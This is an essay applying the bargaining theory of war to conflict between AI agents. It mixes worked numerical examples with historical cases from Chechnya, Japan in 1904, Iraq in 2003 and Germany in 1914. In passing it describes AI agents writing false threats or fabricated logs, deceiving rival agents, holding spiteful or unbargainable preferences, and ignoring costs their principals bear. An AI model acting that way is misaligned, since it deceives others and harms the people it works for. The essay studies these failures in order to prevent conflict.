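# Threats, commitment problems and bargaining failure between AI systems, with lessons from past wars

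## Working out whether a peaceful deal exists

AI safety research on conflict between AI systems takes most of its theory from political scientists who study war. It concerns AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals by choosing and taking actions with little supervision. Two agents with opposed aims might fight, or carry out threats against each other, even when both would have done better to settle. The damage might be no worse than that of a ruinous lawsuit between two firms, but it could be far greater if the agents controlled weapons or critical infrastructure.

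Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, use the term "costly conflict" only for an outcome that every agent involved would have exchanged for some other available outcome. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system with broadly human capabilities.) Opposed interests alone do not produce costly conflict, since two agents haggling over a price have opposed interests and usually reach a deal. A strike is a costly conflict if it ends, after two lost months, on a wage both sides could have signed on the first day. Nearly every war is also a costly conflict, because fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over, so some division of the undamaged whole would usually have given each of them more than it ends up with. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses the term "inefficiency puzzle" for the question of why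 the parties do not agree on such a division before they fight.

The conflicts discussed here are causal, meaning that the agents affect one another through what they do or say, for example by seizing things, blocking each other, or making threats and promises. A separate literature covers the problems that arise between agents that never interact and only reason about one another.

Several kinds of AI system could end up in a causal conflict. Some would act for a principal, such as a firm competing with another firm or a state facing a rival state. Others might pursue goals that nobody gave them on purpose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to be in strategic competition with humans, much as nations with incompatible goals are with each other. But two AI systems that faithfully serve their developers could also come to the brink of a catastrophe that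 neither developer wants. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. Both governments in 1962 would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one.

Powell traces the formal approach to this question back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) gave the question its present form. Its application to AI owes much to *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Clifton gives reasons to think that the older results will need reworking for machines. AI systems may be able to commit themselves in ways that people cannot, to modify themselves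 or build successors, and to model one another closely. Failed bargains may also do more damage as the bargainers become more powerful.

### Fearon's model, with two AI agents

Fearon argues that an explanation of war has to show what stops the parties from finding or accepting a settlement that would give them the same result without the losses of fighting. Two common explanations don't do this. The first is that no world government stops states from fighting, which explains why war is possible but not why anyone chooses it over a less wasteful way to get the same result. The second is that each side expects to gain more from war than it will lose. But a side that expects this could expect to do even better from a settlement that gave it the same gains without the losses.

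To see when a settlement exists, suppose that two AI agents, A and B, dispute 100 units of computing capacity. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the allocation of computing power among stakeholders as one example of what AI systems might one day bargain over. A and B could fight for the capacity, by sabotage or in the courts. A would win with probability 0.6, and the winner would take all 100 units. Whoever won, the fight would use up the equivalent of 10 units of A's resources and 15 of B's.

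A's expected result from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. A should therefore accept any settlement that gives it at least 50 units, and B should accept any that gives A at most 75, since that leaves B at least 25. Any share for A between 50 and 75 is better than fighting for both of them, and these shares make up the bargaining range. More generally, suppose the whole stake is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *a* for A and *b* for B. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*.

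The width of the range is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the fight, which here is 25 units. Lower costs therefore leave less room for a deal. If both costs fell by half, A would insist on at least 55 units and B would concede no more than 67.5. A change in the odds moves the range without closing it. If A had a 0.9 chance of winning, it would demand at least 80 units, and B, whose expected payoff from fighting would be −5 units, would give up everything rather than fight.

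The costs in this calculation are relative to the stakes. A cost of 10 means A would give up 10 units of capacity to avoid the damage. If A cared half as much about capacity, the same damage would count as 20, and A would settle for less. So an agent's willingness to fight depends on both how much it wants the prize and how badly the fight would hurt it.

Even when a range of peaceful deals exists, the present arrangement may lie outside it. Suppose that A holds 30 of the 100 units today but expects 50 from a fight. A would rather fight than leave things as they are, so peace requires B to hand over at least 20 units. B would do better to hand over 20 than to fight. Both agents therefore want a deal, but they disagree about which one. If B could make one final offer and knew all the numbers, it would offer A 50 (or slightly more) and keep 50 for itself, twice what it would get from a fight.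 B would then gain all 25 units saved by not fighting. If A made the final offer, A would take 75 and gain those 25 units instead.

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions, which he regards as mild. The parties must recognise that there is one true chance of A winning, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither party can be risk-seeking. The stake must also be divisible finely enough that some possible share falls inside the range. This last condition easily holds for 100 units of computing capacity, but it is less obvious that it holds for other things AI systems might dispute.

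### Stakes that do not divide

Suppose that A and B will jointly train a successor system and disagree about its specification, the document that sets out how the system should behave. Each has its own draft, which it values at 100, and values the other's at 0. No compromise between the drafts makes sense. The odds of winning a fight and the damage it does are as before. Whichever draft they agree on, one agent gets 0, which is less than it expects from fighting (50 for A, 25 for B). The bargaining range therefore seems to contain nothing they can choose.

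Fearon accepted that indivisible issues could logically explain war but doubted that they explained many actual wars. Most disputes involve several issues, and the parties can trade one against another. A could take the specification and give B 30 units of something else, which leaves A with 70 and B with 30. Princes once routinely bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Parties can also take turns. The immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would have the Spanish throne, and nobody seems to have proposed that the candidates alternate. Fearon's explanation is that domestic politics made the throne indivisible, because alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable.

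Powell goes further and denies that indivisible stakes are a separate cause of war. He argues that a war over something that can't be divided is already a lottery for it, and that the parties could hold the same lottery without the destruction of fighting. Clifton restates the idea with an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Both trust a war simulator in which the first country wins a certain share of runs, and they award the territory to the winner of a single run.

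For A and B this means a draw that gives A's specification a 0.6 chance. A's expected result rises from 50 to 60 and B's from 25 to 40. Each gains what it would have lost by fighting. The same reasoning covers any method of settling the dispute, however complicated, that imposes losses on both sides, because a draw can have the same odds without those losses.

Whichever agent loses the draw would rather fight than honour the result. The loser gets nothing from the lottery, but if the military odds have not changed, A could still expect 50 from fighting and B could expect 25. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court anyway. In Clifton's payoff table for the simulated conflict, each country can surrender or take part in the simulation, but neither can send in its army after a bad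 draw.

According to this reply, an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting exists even when the stake is indivisible, but it is difficult to get the loser to keep it. Both sides must also trust the simulator, which they can do only if they agree on the odds. I think the reply is logically sound, but that doesn't show it would help people in a real dispute, and the wars in Chechnya are a hard case for it.

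### Chechnya and Tatarstan

Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that some disputes over territory really are hard to settle by bargaining, and Powell names her work among the accounts he disputes. On her theory, ethnic war is likely when a minority demands full independence for the land it lives on and the state regards that land as indivisible. If either condition is missing, the two sides can usually strike a deal. She supports this mainly by comparing two republics inside Russia that pressed Moscow for more independence after 1991. According to a Brookings history of the Chechen wars (2002), they were the only two republics that refused to sign the federation treaty President Boris Yeltsin proposed in 1992.

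Tatarstan signed a treaty with Moscow in February 1994, after two years of negotiation over taxes and oil revenue, both of which can be divided. Toft attributes the settlement to where Tatars lived. They made up 48.5 per cent of the republic's population, ethnic Russians made up 43.2 per cent, and about two-thirds of all Tatars lived outside the republic. A Tatar leader had neither the numbers nor a convincing claim to found a nation state, and the republic's leader, Mintimer Shaimiev, never asked for one.

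Chechens made up some 715,000 of the just over one million people in Chechnya, and they remembered their mass deportation under Stalin. Their leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, declared independence in November 1991 and stood by it. Russian troops entered Chechnya at the end of 1994.

Moscow feared the precedent that Chechen independence would set more than the loss of Chechnya itself, which produced less than one per cent of Russia's industrial output and drained the federal budget. Russia had many other minorities concentrated in their own regions, and in December 1994 Yeltsin asked parliament whether it was ready for the domino effect of letting one republic leave. He later wrote that his security council had agreed: "We cannot stand idly by while a piece of Russia breaks off."

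Money did not settle the dispute, and Toft's paper leaves it somewhat unclear which side rejected that option. A footnote lists the Chechens among peoples who refused side-payments. In the case study, Moscow would not even discuss oil with Chechnya, though it let Tatarstan sell half of its own. Both accounts may be true. The Moscow Times' *Chechnya Peace From Split Hairs* recounts that during later peace talks in Grozny, the two sides were about to sign a text when a Russian negotiator, asked whether Chechnya would stay in Russia, answered, "Where else could they go?" The Chechen side protested that independence was not negotiable, and the signing fell through.

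If Moscow and Grozny had agreed on the odds of a Russian victory and drawn lots for independence on those terms, the draw would not have been equivalent to the war. Moscow fought partly to show other republics how much they would suffer if they sought independence. A republic that won its freedom in a draw would have shown them that they could try without suffering. This is an objection to Powell's reply as a practical proposal, because Moscow wanted some of the harm that a lottery would have avoided. It is a weaker objection to his theory. Moscow needed a destructive demonstration only because the other republics could not be sure how hard it would fight, and that uncertainty is an information problem.

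What happened next fits Powell's argument better. The first war ended with a Russian withdrawal and an agreement that, according to Brookings, put off the question of Chechnya's status until 2001. By postponing the question, both governments compromised on an issue that supposedly could not be divided. Keeping the agreement proved harder than reaching it, and Russian troops returned in September 1999, more than a year before the deferral was due to end. The case is imperfect evidence for Powell, because Moscow justified the new war by a series of bombings that it blamed on Chechens, and the dispute over status may have had little to do with the timing.

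Toft's wider evidence is mixed. In her statistical analysis of 237 cases, groups that formed a regional majority were more likely to see violence, as her theory predicts. Her measure of a state's worry about precedent had the predicted sign but was not statistically significant. The claim about precedent therefore rests mostly on two republics and the statements of Russian politicians. The comparison does show fairly well that the same government, with the same fear, could make a deal when the other side's demands could be divided. For AI systems, this suggests looking at whether each agent's demands can be divided. Agents can share a data centre by the hour, but sole authority over it is much harder to divide.

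### Preferences that can close the range

All of this assumes that the agents would rather not fight, other things being equal. Clifton and colleagues distinguish two worries. The first is that advanced AI systems might fail to avoid a conflict that is bad by their own standards. The second is that a conflict that looks terrible to us might not be bad by theirs, in which case that difference in preferences would explain the fighting.

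Spite is the clearest example. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in a summary of its work on making AI systems less spiteful, defines it as a terminal preference for frustrating the preferences of others. ("Terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake.) In this example, even strong spite doesn't close the range, because B can always get A to agree by offering it a larger share. Suppose that A counts every unit B ends up with as a loss of one unit to itself. A's minimum then rises from 50 units to 62.5. If A weighs B's units three times as heavily as its own, the minimum is 68.75. As A's spite grows, the minimum approaches 75 but never reaches it, because capacity that B signs away hurts B as much as capacity that B loses in a fight.

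That changes if B is spiteful too. When each agent values a unit the other loses as much as a unit it gains, the only division both would accept gives A 62.5 units. If both are any more spiteful, no deal exists. There can also be no deal when only A is spiteful, if a fight would hurt B more than losing everything. For example, if B's cost of fighting rises from 15 to 65, B expects to end a fight at minus 25 and would hand over all 100 units to prevent it. An A that puts more than two units of value on each unit B loses would still refuse, since only a fight can push B below zero. Drawing lots does not help, because it spares B the losses that A wants to inflict. This second case seems to me more worrying for powerful AI systems, which may be able to do far more harm than the original dispute was worth.

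Fearon thought that an appetite for risk, by contrast, could eliminate the bargaining range. He compared a leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler, and Hitler was his one possible example. Suppose that A and B both value a share by its square, so that half of the capacity is worth only a quarter of the whole. Something like this would be true of agents whose projects need most of the machines at once. If fighting is still worth 50 to A and 25 to B, A now needs about 71 units to match it and B needs 50. Only 100 units are available, so no split satisfies both. A lottery for the whole capacity at the agreed odds would satisfy both, because it is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Powell therefore treats risk-loving agents in the same way as indivisible stakes: they can avoid fighting by agreeing to a gamble, if they can trust each other to honour the result.

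Some parties hold values they will not trade. Toft describes a homeland as part of a group's identity, not an object for exchange. People who see their land this way may risk losing it in a war yet refuse a deal that carries a smaller chance of losing it. Powell's argument compares outcomes and their probabilities, so it does not apply to a party that cares how an outcome comes about. AI systems could acquire the same trait. The Center on Long-Term Risk's article on coordination between developers describes agents that reject any offer below their standard of fairness, even when they know war will follow, either because training rewarded such stubbornness or because they learned it by imitating people. If A refuses on principle to accept less than 80 units and B will not offer more than 75, they fight.

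The last possibility is that whoever decides to fight does not bear the costs. Fearon left this out of his model, which treats each state as a single actor, though he said he thought it very important in practice. Suppose, in the example, that A's operator bears the 10 units of cost and A ignores them. A's minimum rises to 60, which shrinks the range to 60 to 75. A deal still exists because B still bears its own costs. The range closes only if A's decision-maker gains more from the fight itself than B's cost of 15. A politician whose career would be made by a short war is in that position, and so, possibly, is an AI agent whose training rewarded it for beating rivals and whose principal bears the costs.

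If A and B are rational, dislike waste, care about outcomes and bear the losses from their own fights, they have a bargaining range, or at worst a lottery, that both prefer to fighting. Clifton follows Powell in concluding that only private information or a commitment problem could then explain a fight between them. With private information, each agent knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has a motive to bluff about them. In a commitment problem, both can see the deal, but both can also see that one of them would later gain by breaking it. Clifton adds that some AI systems may run on learned habits that no theory of rational choice describes well. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems. It rates both explanations as especially likely there, private information because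 AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret, and commitment problems partly because the balance of power between the two sides may shift.

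## Checking whether hidden strength or resolve blocks the deal

Suppose A still has a 0.6 chance of winning the 100 units of computing capacity and would still lose 10 by fighting, but does not know how much B would lose. B could lose either 5 units or 35. If B would lose 5, it expects to net 35 units from a fight and will refuse any smaller share. If B would lose 35, it expects to net only 5 and will accept as little as that. A makes one final offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

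A could make an offer inside the bargaining range whichever kind of B it faces. Either kind would accept 35 units (strictly, a shade more), leaving A with 65. If A offers 5, it keeps 95 if B's costs are high, but if they are low, B refuses and A gets a fight worth 50. Let *q* be the probability that B's costs are high. Offering 5 is then worth 95*q* + 50(1 − *q*) to A, which is more than 65 whenever *q* is above one third. If *q* is one half, offering 5 is worth 72.5, so A does so. Half the time, this leads to a fight that destroys 15 units.

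A knowingly takes this risk because the likely gain outweighs it. Fearon shows that this happens under very broad conditions, as long as A's own costs are not too large. With *q* at one half, A would play safe only if its cost of fighting rose from 10 to more than 25. The example also counts against the historian Geoffrey Blainey's well-known claim that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. A and B agree exactly about their strength, but A doesn't know B's resolve, meaning how much cost B will bear to get its way.

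A cannot learn B's costs just by asking. If A believed the answer, a B with high costs would claim low costs and collect 35 units instead of 5. Both kinds of B would therefore give the same answer, and the chance of a fight would still be one half. So ignorance alone cannot explain a fight between rational agents, since both could gain by clearing it up. Something must also stop the informed side from telling the truth, or the other side from believing it.

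German leaders had this difficulty with Russia in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders were already discounting such statements. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

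To be believed, B has to do something that a less resolute B would be unwilling to do. States build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliances, or make public promises that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. These signals carry information, but Fearon points out that they can also make war more likely. Mobilising troops separates resolute states from bluffers because it creates a real danger of fighting, which resolute states fear less. An agent with many rivals may even fight a war it expects to lose, in order to show the others that it is hard to subdue. Fearon suggests the Chechens as one example.

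### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Whether B is hiding its costs or its strength matters a good deal. *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal models by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), shows that if only the costs are hidden, some compromise is better for both sides than fighting, whatever B's costs are. The parties can divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning. A would get 60 units, more than the 50 it expects from fighting, and B would get 40, more than the 35 or 5 it expects from fighting, depending on its costs. Both would accept this split if an impartial mediator proposed it and the only alternative was a fight. The fight in the example therefore depends on A's power to make a final offer. A expects 72.5 units from its gamble, more than the split would give it, so it doesn't want a mediator.

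Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Suppose A knows that a fight would cost B 15 units, but doesn't know whether B is strong, in which case A wins with probability 0.3, or weak, in which case A wins with probability 0.9. If A thinks the two equally likely, it expects 50 units from a fight. A strong B expects 55 and so would leave A no more than 45. No single split satisfies both A and a strong B. The split would have to depend on how strong B is, and then a weak B would claim to be strong. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace in this situation. A strong B can get its larger share only by running a risk of war that a weak B would not accept.

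But uncertainty blocks a deal only if it is large compared with the cost of fighting. If A's chances of winning were 0.5 against a strong B and 0.7 against a weak one, a strong B would settle for 35 units and A would settle for 50. Any split that gave each side at least that much would keep the peace, even if A didn't know which B it faced. Someone judging a real rivalry should therefore compare the size of the uncertainty with the damage a fight would do.

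### Japan and Russia in 1904

Fearon's main historical example of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War. During 1903 the two governments exchanged proposals about Korea and Manchuria, and Russia made no real concession. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which they thought would divert too many resources. But they were almost certain that Russia would win, so they didn't expect Japan to dare to attack. Most European observers shared their view of the odds. At the council that decided for war on 4 February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately.

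These estimates add up to far more than 1. If Russia put its own chance of winning at 0.95, for example, the two sides could have found a deal only if they expected their combined losses from fighting to equal at least 45 per cent of what was at stake.

Japan knew several things that Russia did not. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their largely untested army. On Fearon's reading, Japan would gladly have shared this information if doing so had produced a settlement. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

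Blainey instead attributes such optimism to national moods that have no basis in fact, which would make Russia's confidence a delusion. Many Russians did have a low opinion of the Japanese army, which gives his account some support. But the historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, thinks this opinion may have come from a Japanese policy of secrecy. Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally and knew more about its forces, was the main European power that did not share it. This is what one would expect if the problem was a lack of information, though it does not rule out prejudice as well.

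The chief of staff thought Japan's chances were even only if it attacked immediately. If he was right, Japan's leaders also had a reason to hurry that sharing information would not have removed. Fearon's case is therefore strong evidence that Russia was badly informed, but weaker evidence that better information would have been enough to prevent the war.

### Iraq before the 2003 invasion

In 2003, Iraq was weaker than the United States believed but could not prove it. The United States led a coalition to overthrow Saddam Hussein, believing he had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had secretly destroyed these weapons in the summer of 1991 and closed the programmes soon afterwards, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Saddam ordered the destruction only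 after an attempt to hide some of the weapons from United Nations inspectors had come to light. Iraq kept no documents that could have proved the destruction to the inspectors, according to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*.

A familiar explanation of what followed is that Saddam wanted Iran, his enemy in the war of the 1980s, to suspect that he still had the weapons, and the same ambiguity persuaded Washington that he did. In terms of the model, Iraq bluffed one rival about its strength and then could not tell another the truth without the first learning it too.

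*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains Iraq's behaviour without relying on a bluff aimed at Iran. Both further admissions and continued denial made it unlikely that the sanctions on Iraq would end. When Iraq revealed the extent of its past biological weapons work in 1995, inspectors and American leaders concluded that it must have more to hide. Braut-Hegghammer also stresses that the regime had trouble controlling its own officials. In August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, yet officials kept acting as though they had something to hide. That order is hard to reconcile with the idea that Saddam was determined to keep up a bluff. He may have been content to leave Iran some doubt, but the confusion inside his government seems to explain more of Iraq's behaviour after 1995.

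Scholars also disagree about whether the weapons were the main reason for the invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which holds that the Bush administration wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and Iraq's links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, even perfect proof that Iraq had disarmed might not have prevented the war. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, list Iraq among the wars that researchers have blamed on fear and misperception. They use "mistrust" to mean uncertainty about an adversary's aims or capabilities and "misperception" to mean a failure to observe its actions correctly. Both were present in Iraq, because the Americans distrusted Saddam and could not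 observe what he had destroyed.

### What AI systems could hide

An AI agent might be in Japan's position if its strength came from a software flaw it had found in a rival's systems. It could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but the rival would then repair it. A developer could be in Iraq's position after deleting a dangerous model. Without trustworthy records, it could not easily show that the model was gone, and even with them it would struggle to show that nobody had kept a copy. A developer that runs many agents could also have Saddam's trouble with his officials, since one agent's suspicious behavior can discredit an honest statement by the rest.

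Resolve may be even harder to establish than strength. Clifton and colleagues ask how an agent could prove how much it values conflict relative to peace, even if its goals were written as an explicit mathematical function. Current neural networks have tendencies spread across a great many parameters instead of such a function, and a rival may be unable to interpret those parameters even with full access.

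A language model can write a false threat, a false assurance or a fabricated activity log in seconds. The costly signals that states use depend on things such as armies and voters. An AI agent acting for a firm could stake the firm's money or reputation, but an agent with goals of its own might have no public to punish it for backing down. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents read each other's programs before acting, and reports that the agents sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

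There is also some evidence that training can teach an agent to hold out for too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues on negotiation under incomplete information. An agent trained by reinforcement (trial and reward) failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model that imitated people. This fits the logic of A's gamble, because an agent that learns from its own score has reason to risk a breakdown for a better deal. However, a 2017 system is only weak evidence about today's systems.

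### When agents can prove what they say

AI systems may also have a solution that governments lack. In the first example, A cannot trust what B says because B can lie. If B could instead show A evidence that cannot be faked, B could stay silent but not mislead. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under a range of conditions, this is enough to reveal all the hidden information.

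Suppose that B's cost of fighting is 5, 15, 25 or 35, each equally likely, and that A and B always split the savings from peace evenly, based on what A believes the cost to be. B would get 42.5, 37.5, 32.5 or 27.5 units respectively if it proved its cost. If B proves nothing, A assumes the average cost of 20 and gives B 35 units. B does better by proving its cost if that cost is 5 or 15, so A infers that a silent B has a cost of 25 or 35 and cuts the silent share to 30. B then also does better by proving a cost of 25. Only the weakest B, with a cost of 35, has nothing to gain from proof, so A can infer that cost from silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

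It can break down in several ways. In the original example, where A makes one final offer, a B with a cost of 5 that proves it gets 35 units, which is no more than it could get by fighting. The whole 15 units saved go to A. If proof costs B anything at all, B won't bother. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this kind of situation, in which an informed counterpart leaves the other side only just enough to accept. It finds that the side with the evidence may even end up worse off, in some equilibria, than if it had been unable to disclose anything. (In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its strategy alone.)

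Unraveling can also fail if A is unsure whether B can prove its strength. A has reason to read silence as weakness only if it believes a strong B would have offered proof. If some strong AI systems cannot offer proof because nobody can interpret their networks, a weak system can stay silent and pass for one of them.

The exception that matters most for conflict is that proof of strength may expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which country A does not know whether country B's army is strong, or which of two places is its weak point. Suppose A would gain 10 units from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 15 from one on the wrong place. A won't attack while it thinks the two places are equally likely. But an inspection that revealed B's strength would also reveal the weak point, which A could then attack without risk. A strong B may therefore refuse inspection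 and fight, even though inspection would have led to a better offer. Japan's war plans in 1904 were a secret of this kind. B could solve the problem by proving its strength and nothing else, but Clifton and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to limit what an inspection reveals.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each agent hands its decisions to a device whose actions can depend on which devices the others have chosen. B's device reveals B's private information only to a device that will reveal A's in return and carry out the agreed settlement, which can include not exploiting the weak point. If A submits any other device, B's device reveals nothing and punishes A. A then has no reason to cheat, because it would be punished without learning B's private information.

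They prove that agents with such devices can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it, including outcomes that waste nothing. The devices also get around the problem of hidden strength in the case where A's chance of winning was either 0.3 or 0.9. B could prove which it was, and they could then divide the capacity accordingly, with 30 units for A and 70 for B if B is strong, or 90 for A and 10 for B if B is weak. A strong B would get 70 units instead of the 55 it expects from a fight, and a weak B would get 10 instead of minus 5. A would get 10 more than it expects from a fight in either case. A weak B could not pass itself off as strong, because its device discloses only the truth.

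One way to build this would be for each agent to place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code but not act on the outside world. The copies would report only what the devices had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. The agents would not need a mediator, but they would need to trust the box. Reading another agent's code can also help to secure promises.

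The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but agents might still fail to settle on it, especially if they disagree about which of many efficient outcomes is fair. It also assumes that agents can verify one another's private information and make binding conditional commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither present AI systems nor human institutions can do this to the degree required. An agent would have to show that the code it shared was the code that governed its behaviour. Sharing that code might also reveal the secrets the device was supposed to protect, unless developers kept them in a separate module. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton also raise the compatibility problem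 and think that developers may have to coordinate in advance to avoid it, but competing developers may be unwilling to do so.

Even very capable AI systems might be unable to fully check a rival's resolve. Clifton and colleagues suggest that a very complex system's willingness to fight may have no short description, so a rival could discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations of what the system would do. They also see a danger much earlier, because an agent that stops to design a more transparent successor may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine one another's inner workings. In that case, the first ones to face each other might handle hidden information little better than governments have.

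## Checking whether a promise would survive a shift in power

Even if A and B each knew exactly how strong the other was and how much it would lose by fighting, they might still fight if the odds of winning were about to change. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of computing capacity today and another 100 tomorrow. A fight today would settle both days, with the winner getting all 200 units, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. A has a 0.7 probability of winning today, but this will drop to 0.1 by tomorrow, when B will have finished a much better system.

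Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units to A and 50 to B. If A keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 units today. Tomorrow B could fight for tomorrow's 100 units and expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, so B will leave A no more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to A, which is less than 130, so A attacks today.

A split of 140 units for A and 60 for B would have left each of them 10 units better off than the fight does. This split would require B to hand over everything today and another 40 units tomorrow. B would gladly promise this, but A knows that tomorrow B would do better to fight than to hand over more than 20. This is a commitment problem, and A responds to it with a preventive attack. Even if B plans no aggression, A fears the deal it will have to accept once B is stronger. B also suffers from being unable to bind itself, since it ends up with 50 units instead of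 60.

### How large and how fast

If A's chance tomorrow were 0.5, A would not attack. B could then expect only 40 units from a fight tomorrow, so A might get as much as 60, which with today's 100 would make peace worth up to 160 to A. Even if B could dictate tomorrow's terms, it would have to leave A the 40 units that A could expect from fighting. Peace would then be worth 140 to A, still more than the 130 from attacking. A would break even at a chance of 0.2 if it gets the best possible terms tomorrow, and at 0.4 if B dictates them.

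How fast power shifts matters separately from how far it shifts. Suppose two sides divide 100 units on each of four days, and a fight on any day settles all the remaining days but loses each side 10 units. If A's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.1 after the first day and stays there, fighting at once is worth 270 to A and peace is worth at most 140. If the chance instead falls in steps, from 0.7 to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.1, B can hand over 100 units on each of the first two days, 70 on the third and nothing on the fourth. A then receives 270, as much as it expected from fighting at once, and would not gain by attacking on any later day. B keeps 130 units instead of the 110 it expected from a fight. A doesn't have to trust a promise, because what B hands over each day makes up for what A loses by waiting another day to fight.

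Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can lead to war. In the example, the danger depends on how much bargaining strength A would lose by waiting another day, compared with how much B can hand over before then.

A must also expect the decline to have a reason to attack before it happens. Suppose, in the two-day case, that B's new system might fail, which would leave A's chance of winning at 0.7. If A expects the best possible terms tomorrow, it attacks only when it thinks the new system is more than five-sixths likely to work. If A expects B to dictate terms, it attacks when it thinks the system is more than one-half likely to work. A could therefore start a war over an expected shift that would never have happened.

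### The advantage of striking first

A preventive attack is easy to confuse with a pre-emptive one, in which a side attacks because it expects the other to attack at any moment. Suppose two equally strong agents dispute 100 units on a single day, each would lose 10 units by fighting, and whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65. Each agent expects 55 units from striking first. No division of 100 gives both of them 55, so the bargaining range is empty. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 0.55, each would expect 45 and they could settle. The range is empty when the difference between an agent's expected result from striking first and from being attacked first (here 30 units) is larger than the combined loss from fighting (20 units).

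In a pre-emptive attack, power shifts when one agent strikes first, even if neither was in decline. This is why Powell groups pre-emptive and preventive attacks together, though their remedies differ. Two AI agents that could each disable the other's servers in seconds would be safer if both kept backups out of reach. Backups would do little to help an agent that expects a rival to overtake it next year.

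Powell's third kind of commitment problem is bargaining over something that itself affects future power. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria, where a concession would change who was likely to win the next war. Computing capacity may be similar, since an agent can use the capacity it wins to become stronger. That could help A and B, because if B gives up capacity in exchange for peace, this may also slow B's rise.

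He also describes a mechanism that involves no shift in power. Defending the present arrangement costs something every day, and a fight might end that expense for good. Suppose A and B split 100 units evenly on each of ten days, but each must spend 15 a day on defences. Armed peace then gives each of them 350 units. Suppose also that a fight at even odds would cost each side 100 but free the winner from needing defences. Fighting would then be worth 400 to each, so both would rather fight than stay armed, although a peace without defences would give each of them 500.

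### Germany and Russia in July 1914

In his letter of 18 July 1914, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted bluster in St Petersburg and also gave a reason not to shrink from war. He wrote that Russia was not yet ready to fight but would be in a few years, when it would have its strategic railways and Baltic fleet and would crush Germany by weight of numbers. He expected Germany's own alliance to grow weaker in the meantime. He added that he did not want a preventive war. Jagow later said that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had told him that spring that Germany should fight one while it could still win.

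These fears meet all three conditions. Russia was due to complete its army reforms and railway modernisation by 1917, so the Germans could predict when the shift would come. They also had reason to think it would be large, because their war plan required them to defeat France before Russia could mobilise, and faster Russian railways would ruin that plan. Three years left Germany little time to raise a bigger army or find new allies. Russia had no obvious way to promise that it would not use its new strength, short of giving up the railways.

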